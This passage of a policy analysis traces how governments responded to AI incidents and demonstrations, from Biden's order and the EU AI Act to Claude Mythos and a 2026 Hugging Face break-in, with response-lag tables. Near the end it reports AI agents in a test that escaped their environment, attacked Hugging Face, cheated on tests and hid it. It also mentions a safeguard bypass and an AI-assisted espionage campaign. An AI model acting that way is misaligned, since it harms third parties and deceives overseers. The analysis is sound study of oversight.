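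Most of the order bound only those bodies. The main exception was section 4.2 (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The commerce secretary had 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests. Until officials chose another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

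President Trump revoked the order after 448 days, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was on a list of 78 orders and memoranda that he revoked that day. The opening of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. However, the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised to revoke the order.

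Biden's order gave the government's standards institute 270 days to write guidance on the risks of generative AI, and the institute published it on the 270th day. That guidance stayed in place after the order was revoked. The reporting duty was less durable because the Commerce Department, which had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, had not finished it when Trump took office.

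Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, anticipated some of this in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), published seven weeks before the revocation. He argued that safety advocates had tried to get too much from the political opportunity that ChatGPT created. They had sought rules for dangers that did not yet exist, so the burdens would come before the benefits, and this had helped create an organised opposition. His main example was California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophic harms, and which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Leicht thought government safety institutes were a better approach because they built expertise and provoked less resistance.

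His judgement has held up in part. The American and British institutes both survived a change of political mood, though in 2025 both governments renamed them without the word "safety". But the defeat in California was partly reversed exactly a year after Newsom's veto, when he signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

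### The EU AI Act and the choice of end point

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's launch. The proposal regulated AI systems by their use, with a few bans, strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and few requirements for the rest. A model with many uses fits poorly into such a scheme. Member state governments had noticed this problem by late 2021, when their drafts began to address "general purpose" AI. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, would have extended some high-risk duties to such systems and left the details to a later Commission decision.

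ChatGPT led European legislators to seek more detailed rules for general-purpose AI models. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on "foundation models", including risk assessment and a public summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead, which put the AI Act in doubt for some weeks. The compromise has two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

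So the act was coming anyway, but ChatGPT shaped much of its chapter on general-purpose models. The lag between ChatGPT's release and that chapter depends on which date is used as the endpoint.

| End point | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament adopts its negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 196 |
| Negotiators reach political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| Presidents of Parliament and Council sign the act | 13 June 2024 | 561 |
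| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| Bans on a few uses of AI begin to apply | 2 February 2025 | 795 |
| First duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |
| Duties reach models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 1,706 |

Most accounts use 373 days, which makes the European Union look about as fast as the United States. On day 373, however, no text was final and no company had a new duty, whereas Biden's order took effect when he signed it. The date of "entry into force" is also misleading, because in EU law an act legally exists from that date but its duties start later. If we count to the date when duties apply, as with the other laws here, the figure for general-purpose models is 976 days. It would be 1,706 for the model behind the original ChatGPT, because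 that model was on the market well before August 2025.

Even these dates can move. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's duties on high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026.

### DeepSeek and the government's own phones

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower price. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

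Governments responded within days, but mostly to the company's nationality and its handling of data. The Garante restricted DeepSeek on 30 January, after the company replied that European data law did not apply to it. Texas banned the app from state devices the next day, and Taiwan and Australia soon did the same for their governments. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in mid-February and allowed them again in late April.

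Banning an app from government devices is among the easiest binding measures for a government to adopt. The government can act as an employer, without the legislature, and the ban places no duty on the developer. Many of the same governments had also recently written one for TikTok. Within three weeks, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban DeepSeek from federal devices. The provision that became law was narrower, covering the Department of Defense, and it passed in the annual defence act, as two of the drone measures had.

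Washington's response to the capability itself was less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, as many in Congress had demanded after R1. By July it had told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

### Deaths and injuries on the road

| Incident | Response | Date | Lag in days | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe death, 18 March 2018 | Arizona suspends Uber's tests | 26 March 2018 | 8 | Uber never resumed there |
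| | Federal order to report crashes | 29 June 2021 | 1,199 | Loosened in 2025 |
| Cruise crash, 2 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Owner ended the service in 2024 |
| Biden robocall, 21 January 2024 | US regulator rules on cloned voices | 8 February 2024 | 18 | Courts may now disagree with it |
| | Regulator fines the organiser | 26 September 2024 | 249 | Jury acquitted him of separate state charges |
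| Taylor Swift deepfakes, 25 January 2024 | Take It Down Act | 19 May 2025 | 480 | Platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026 |
| Lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, 22 October 2024 | California enacts chatbot law | 13 October 2025 | 356 | In force on 1 January 2026 |
| Grok's undressing images, news of 2 January 2026 | Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January 2026 | 8 | Lifted within weeks |
| | UK offence of creating such images in force | 6 February 2026 | 35 | Enacted in June 2025 |

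An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber stopped its tests the next day. A week later, Arizona's governor, who had courted the company, suspended its permission to test in the state. Neither Arizona nor Congress passed a law in response.

At the time, Congress was considering a bill that would mostly have loosened the rules on self-driving cars by exempting more vehicles from safety standards and stopping states from setting their own. The House had passed its version in 2017. Several Democrats were already holding up the Senate's version before the crash, and it expired at the end of 2018. The crash may have helped to prevent a law, an effect that a count of laws passed after incidents would miss.

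The federal road safety agency first ordered manufacturers to report crashes involving automated driving in June 2021. By then, a series of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance system had given it stronger reasons to do so. The agency relaxed the order in 2025.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's motor vehicle department already controlled Cruise's permits and could suspend them without a vote. It did so 22 days after the crash, partly because, by its account, the company had not at first shown officials footage of the dragging. Federal prosecutors and regulators later imposed penalties over incomplete reports, and General Motors closed the taxi business in December 2024. California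 also passed a law in 2024 that lets police cite driverless cars for traffic violations.

These two crashes are a small selection of the incidents with autonomous vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 between July 2014 and February 2025 in a public database built from media reports. The database favours high-profile cases, so it undercounts minor ones. Calculating a base rate would require the outcome of every incident, not just the two best-known.

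### Cloned voices and sexual deepfakes

Two days before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers need a person's consent to use one in a robocall.

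The FCC had started asking questions about AI and robocalls the previous November, and the ruling only interpreted a 1991 law the agency already enforced. The ruling had little to do with the punishment that followed, because the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million under a separate, existing ban on falsifying caller ID. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges in June 2025. That month the Supreme Court also held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so the ruling still stands but is weaker.

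Sexual deepfakes took longer because Congress had to write a new offence. Fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X on 25 January 2024. Within five days, senators introduced a bill to let victims sue. The Senate passed it that July, but the House ignored it. Congress instead enacted the Take It Down Act, which Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced in June 2024 after girls at a Texas high school became victims of fake nude images. The act makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

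The Take It Down Act nearly passed in December 2024 as part of a spending package, which collapsed. It then passed as a separate bill, by 409 votes to 2 in the House, with the support of the First Lady and large technology companies. In the drone and gene-editing cases, by contrast, Congress changed the law only through bills it had to pass. The act is narrow, no influential person or group defended the conduct it targets, and its main burden falls on platforms that already had removal systems.

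It is debatable whether the Taylor Swift deepfakes led to the federal law. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of deepfake incidents rose permanently to a higher level, while reports of autonomous vehicle incidents rose and fell around particular crises. Legislators were responding to an accumulating problem, and many states had passed their own laws before Congress did. The 480-day lag between the Swift deepfakes and the federal law is calculated correctly, but it is a weak measure of one event's effect.

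### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The public learned of it that October, when his mother sued the company. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies 16 days later, and the parents testified in the Senate five days after that.

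On 13 October 2025 California enacted SB 243. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by violations can sue. The law came 593 days after Setzer's death, 356 after his mother's lawsuit and 48 after the Raine lawsuit. The last interval is the least informative. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January 2025, so the Raine lawsuit could have affected the final votes but not the decision to legislate.

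New York had already included a similar but shorter requirement in its budget law in May. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using many companion chatbots.

### Grok and the laws already in place

Around the turn of 2026, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed. Thousands of these images spread. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. X restricted the feature in mid-January, before any regulator had fined X.

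The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Both laws had taken years to pass, but officials could now use them within weeks. In June 2025, the British Parliament had made it a crime to create such images, but ministers had not brought the offence into force. A forecaster could have found the offence in the statute book on the day the news broke, and ministers brought it into force 35 days later, on 6 February.

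The US Senate again passed the bill to let victims sue, 11 days after the news, eighteen months after it had first done so.

### Incidents that led to a hearing or less

In March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within hours. Microsoft withdrew it, and no government responded. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and again no government responded.

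On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out much of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The campaign was one of the first public cases in which an AI agent had done most of the work of a real cyberattack. Lawmakers questioned the company at a House hearing 34 days later, but the campaign had led to no binding rule by April 2026.

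## What followed the announcement of Claude Mythos in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The announcement described no attack or victim, but it alarmed officials far more than the espionage campaign Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, which by then had led to a hearing but no binding rule.

The US government seemed among the least likely to respond to Mythos. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed an order to curb state AI laws. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override those laws. Because nothing public had suggested that tighter federal rules were coming, Mythos is the clearest case so far of a capability demonstration changing a government's course.

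### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as able to outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, mostly without human guidance, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

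Such a model can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by limiting access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of the same class once it had better safeguards, and began offering them 63 days later.

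US officials heard about Claude Mythos before the public did. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about AI and cyberattacks a week before the announcement, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026). Anthropic also reported continuing talks with US officials about what the model could do. Measuring response time from the 7 April announcement therefore makes the government look slightly faster than it was.

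| Date in 2026 | Step | Days after the announcement | Binding on a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | 0 | No |
| 5 May | Commerce Department announces testing agreements with three developers | 28 | No |
| 6 May | White House adviser compares AI models with new medicines | 29 | No |
| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing of an order | 44 | No |
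| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order | 56 | No |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models | 66 | Yes |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the restriction | 84 | No longer |
| 6 July | Illinois enacts SB 315 | 90 | Yes, from January 2027 |

### From the bank meeting to the cancelled signing

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury. They wanted the banks to know the risks from Mythos and similar models and to protect their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another meeting, which made a same-day response easier.

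Bessent kept pushing for faster action. According to unnamed officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), he thought Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was moving too slowly to protect the financial system and critical infrastructure. The two men also disagreed about who was responsible for that protection.

By early May the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes one version with a formal government review and another that gave officials first access to a model but no power to block its release.

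On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further in public, saying that models which might create vulnerabilities should be released only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Taken literally, this would mean licensing, since a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it.

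Hassett's colleagues immediately distanced themselves from his remark. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote that evening that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. According to Tech Policy Press, she also reportedly played down the remark inside the administration. David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a White House advisory council, argued that the real danger was foreign models. He expected Chinese models to have advanced hacking abilities within six months, and wanted the government to strengthen American systems without interfering with American companies.

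The order that emerged two weeks later was voluntary. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of invited technology executives, but called off the ceremony a few hours before it. Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One Axios source said Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

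Some in the industry and on the right disagreed with the order's critics. OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged the president to sign it and asked for more oversight of powerful models. Some objections concerned details, such as why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws and whether a company that gave Washington a model could still share it with allied governments for testing.

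### What each version would have required

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the unsigned draft in full. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost the same. It cut the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30 and added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition once the period was shorter.

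| Version | What a developer would have had to do | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Options of early May | Give officials first access, or go through a formal review | Not under the first option; perhaps under the second |
| Hassett's comparison, 6 May | Show that a model is safe | Yes |
| Unsigned draft, 21 May | Nothing; it could offer up to 90 days' access | No |
| Signed order, 2 June | Nothing; it can offer up to 30 days' access | No |

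Under the signed order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. A public release may come later. The order sets no penalty for not taking part, and its section on this process cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval.

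The order binds federal agencies. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also required the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding instructions on protecting civilian government systems.

The order's content would have been easier to forecast than its date. On 20 May it would have looked nearly certain that Trump would sign such an order by 31 May, but he signed it two days after that deadline. By 20 May the draft was also known to be voluntary, and E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that the administration had already distanced itself from compulsory review. Hassett's remark was the least accurate guide available to the outcome, although he was the most senior official to have described the plan on the record.

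### The Commerce Department's directive

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence.

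The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The statement also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and the government did not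 give the company its evidence in writing.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two existing legal powers over exports. A 2018 act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

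Both legal grounds went beyond the department's past practice. It had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The law firm found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule to every foreigner in the world.

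A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the courts had little time to test these arguments. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The requirement had lasted 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also refused more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for official testing.

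Before the directive, one security specialist said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review was the most a president could do without Congress. A president may need Congress to impose a general duty to submit models for review. But the order's promise not to require licences does not cover export controls, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Within ten days of the signing, the government was requiring an export licence.

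The directive is hard to classify. It was the first binding measure on a developer, and it came 66 days after the Mythos announcement but three days after the release of the models it restricted. The Amazon finding was closer to an incident than to a demonstration, but officials would probably not have treated a modest gap in one product's safeguards as an emergency if Mythos had not already alarmed them.

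### Britain, the European Union and the banks

Britain and the European Union already had ways of overseeing advanced AI before April. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release by agreement with developers, and it was among the groups that tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, judge its role more settled than anything the American order creates, though it too is voluntary. The EU AI Act's duties on the most powerful models already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaking them. Those duties cover models that a company places on the European market, so it is less clear how they apply to a model that only a few chosen partners can use.

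US decisions also affected other governments. The June directive, read literally, barred everyone who was not American, including British testers. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored access to Mythos 5 only for a group of US organisations and was still discussing international partners with the US government.

The banks received a warning from the April meeting but no new rule. The warning still carries some weight because the Federal Reserve supervises large banks and can already examine their security.

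### Illinois SB 315

Illinois enacted the only lasting binding rule of these months, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It requires large developers of frontier models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and hire independent auditors every year. The act followed laws in California and New York and was the first state law to require outside audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

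Illinois SB 315 was introduced in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory loans, and had been idle since that April. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, filed the AI text as an amendment on 11 May 2026, 34 days after the Mythos announcement. The Senate passed the amended bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

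This bill was less a quick response to Mythos than it appears. Edly-Allen had introduced a bill with the same title on 3 February, nine weeks before the announcement. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), as that earlier bill was numbered, already required safety plans and incident reports and set fines. The idea and much of the content therefore predated Mythos and were borrowed largely from California and New York.

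But the earlier bill had made little progress, with no co-sponsor in its first nine weeks and one missed committee deadline. The first co-sponsor joined on 10 April, three days after the announcement, and nine more had joined by 14 May. The original synopsis does not mention audits, so the audit provisions are the part of the act most likely to have been influenced by the events of the spring.

The legislative calendar could explain some of this, since the session was due to end on 31 May and support often gathers late. Edly-Allen argued publicly, in general terms, for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats). Illinois might well have passed a law like California's within a year or two anyway, and Mythos probably helped it to pass sooner and in a stronger form. The February bill died in committee but its contents became law, so a forecasting question that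 named the bill by number would have resolved as no.

### How much was new

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that the June order may not change how developers deal with the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and the order mostly extends that practice to more agencies. Scientific American, by contrast, described the order as a fundamental shift away from a hands-off approach.

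CSIS is right that the text places no duty on any company. But some of what it counts as existing practice may have been part of the response, because the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only in early May, four weeks after Mythos. Anthropic's cooperation, though, went back nearly two years.

On paper, the new policy consisted of classified testing by the NSA, a clearinghouse, and deadlines for agencies. Some of those agencies had lost much of their capacity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has to help design the tests, had lost a third of its staff since Trump took office, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

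Practice changed more, and the directive probably did more to change it than the order did. Developers now knew that the government could shut off a model within hours on a disputed reading of existing law. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners, which it called a short-term step. The order did not require the developer to agree, but the events of the previous two weeks gave it good reason to.

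The order might also have come without Mythos, though probably later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's hacking abilities by early May, so officials would soon have faced the same problem from another company. Unlike the counter-drone law, which had a bill waiting, the order had no draft under way, and the pressure for it would have come from the arrival of similar models.

### The scheme since August

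The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. An official said in August that it was finished (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. In September, groups on both the left and the right were asking for its release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had previewed the rules, while developers of open models, which anyone can download, had mostly been left out.

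At the end of September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the White House issued another executive order and reached a voluntary accord with the industry. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It remained unclear which models the arrangement covered and whether taking part would stop a company from sharing a model with foreign governments. People in the industry had raised the latter as an objection in May.

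Forecasts about the scheme are hard to score because it is secret. Outsiders can't tell how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or whether officials asked for changes, unless a developer discloses this. Forecasters predicting whether the next model will go through the scheme should therefore ask about something visible, such as whether the developer announces a period of government access or releases the model to selected partners first.

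## What followed the Hugging Face break-in of 2026?

Unlike the Mythos announcement, the July break-in gave Congress a company to question and an organisation that had been harmed. It also came only fifteen weeks before the midterm elections. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced several bills, held a hearing and founded a caucus, but none of the bills had become law.

OpenAI confirmed in the week of 20 July that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took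 part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

The lags below run from 20 July, the Monday of that week, so they may be up to three days too long.

| Response | Date in 2026 | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| House members introduce AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | 3 |
| House members unveil Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | 45 |
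| Senators send OpenAI's chief executive formal questions | 9 September | 51 |
| California's governor signs two laws on outside checks of AI | 9 September | 51 |
| Senate talks stall, and one senator blocks a separate bill | 29 September | 71 |
| Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary accord | End of September | About 70 |
| Senate hearing on rogue agents | 30 September | 72 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 119 |
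| House members launch an AI safety caucus | 19 November | 122 |
| Federal law on rogue agents | None by early December | More than 130 (right-censored) |

### The first bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within three days. It would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down entirely. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down a model that it judged too dangerous. The bill covers a system if its development took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices and the company offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it (Sweezy 2026, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*).

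The idea of a kill switch predates the break-in. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, also included one. The thresholds also make it doubtful that the bill would have covered the system that attacked Hugging Face. According to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the system was an experimental agent, and the bill is aimed at products on sale.

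A month later, the break-in began to affect a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a House committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Of all the proposals, these rules came closest to addressing what had gone wrong at OpenAI. But the bill's block on state laws put off some safety advocates and some Democrats.

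On 3 September the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler unveiled the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the government's standards institute a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents, covering how to inventory agents, test them and keep tamper-proof logs of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) lists Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and several trade and advocacy groups among the bill's supporters. Companies that sell security software have a commercial interest in such standards. The bill would help firms see which agents are running on their networks, but it would do little to make developers contain their own tests.

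None of these bills came to a vote in the House. By mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support.

### The resignation and the Senate talks

In the week of 7 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed similar fears that week.

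The Senate responded faster to Coxon's resignation than it had to the break-in. By 10 September Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. The senators expected to introduce it as early as the following week. People who knew of the talks told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motive, and that the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the midterms. LaCasse relays their account in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

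The resignation revived an earlier proposal. Aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

The senators never published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises what Reuters learned from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

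If the bill had passed in that form, it would have gone much further than Trump's June order, which gave the government no power to stop a release. But it was only loosely connected to the break-in. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and did not mention agents that hack other companies.

The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and wanted independent testing and strong federal standards. She opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws. Some Republicans preferred to start with rules that the industry wrote for itself.

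OpenAI, the company responsible for the break-in, supported legislation. On 9 September it emailed congressional offices, urging them to act at once on "foundational" safety legislation, and its head of global affairs published a plan that included mandatory national requirements. This did not persuade Republican leaders. On 14 September Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

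Delay was easy because the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election, and Johnson had signalled that it would not act before leaving. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the midterms as "essentially shut". The Republican John Kennedy still planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a bill requiring a kill switch that the companies themselves would control. He thought a larger AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the weeks after them.

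By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Semafor that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Nineteen days earlier, the most likely bill had been expected "next week".

### A single objection and a voluntary accord

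On the same day, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill would have required developers to give the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. Cruz objected, which blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Rand Paul had stopped the counter-drone bill in 2024 and the children's safety bill in 2026 in the same way. Such a request can succeed only if no senator objects, so it had little chance with a bill that the president's party opposed.

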